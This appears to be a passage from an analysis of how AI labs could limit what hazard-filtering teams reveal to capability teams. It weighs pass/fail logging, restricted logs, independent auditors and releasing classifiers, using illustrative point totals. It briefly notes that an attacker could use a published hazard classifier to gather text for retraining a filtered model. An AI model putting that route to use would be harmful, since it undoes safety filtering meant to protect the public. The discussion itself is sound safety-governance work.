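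A hazard team could limit what it teaches a capability team in several ways. Applied to the laboratory example, with its illustrative total of 15.9 points, they would do roughly this:

| Limit | Assumed effect | New total | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only pass or fail on general ability | Halves the value of the logs | 11.1 | Harder to notice damage just above the floor |
| Let only a few people open the logs | Cuts the chance that they reach the capability team to 20% | 8.7 | Fewer people can find mistakes |
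| Both | Both | 7.5 | Both |
| Publish the hazard classifier but not the search software | No change inside the company | 15.9 | Other safety teams must build their own tools |

The first limit sets a floor under general ability instead of rewarding improvements. It hides less information than it seems to, because a long list of passes and failures still contains some. With normally distributed scores and small effects, pass-or-fail results carry about 64% as much information as exact scores when half the filters fail, and about 12% when only one in fifty fails. Agents that delete as much as the rules allow will tend to stay close to the floor, where each result is most informative. The floor also hides nothing if the evaluator keeps the exact scores in another file.

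Under a pass/fail test, two filters can both pass even if one has harmed the model's biology capability noticeably more than the other. A team could reduce this problem by measuring exact scores for only its few final candidates, which would reveal far less than exact scores for all 1,200.

Restricting the logs has a larger effect in the example because they account for most of the total. It also hinders outside checking more than any other limit. An outside researcher who sees only the final filter can't tell whether the company tried a better one, rerun a suspicious result, or find out what else the filter removed. This last problem could make censorship harder to detect, because a company could call a political filter a safety measure and cite concern about capabilities as its reason for keeping the records secret.

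Independent auditors would be a reasonable compromise. They could confirm that the model stayed above the floor and read samples of the deleted text without passing the logs to a capability team. The public would have to trust them, and other researchers still couldn't repeat the experiments. Inside the company, the restriction would work only if the people with access to the logs didn't also choose ordinary training data. That may be hard to arrange when few people know how to do either job.

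Releasing hazard-specific classifiers while withholding general search tools achieves little in either example, though it sounds like the easiest limit. A company's capability team already has the company's software. In the university example, withholding the software removes only 0.2 of 4.8 points, and comparable tools are public anyway. The limit would matter more if a group had built a much better search system than anyone else's, but other safety teams would then lose the most by not having it.

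Publishing a hazard classifier can also be dangerous because an attacker could use it to collect text for retraining a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues could be fairly open because their filter targeted knowledge related to biological threats rather than the most dangerous facts. A classifier trained on sensitive documents would be riskier to release, even if capability teams learned almost nothing from it. Its owner could instead let outsiders submit a limited number of pages for scoring, so they could check some of what the classifier misses but couldn't easily use it to search the whole web.
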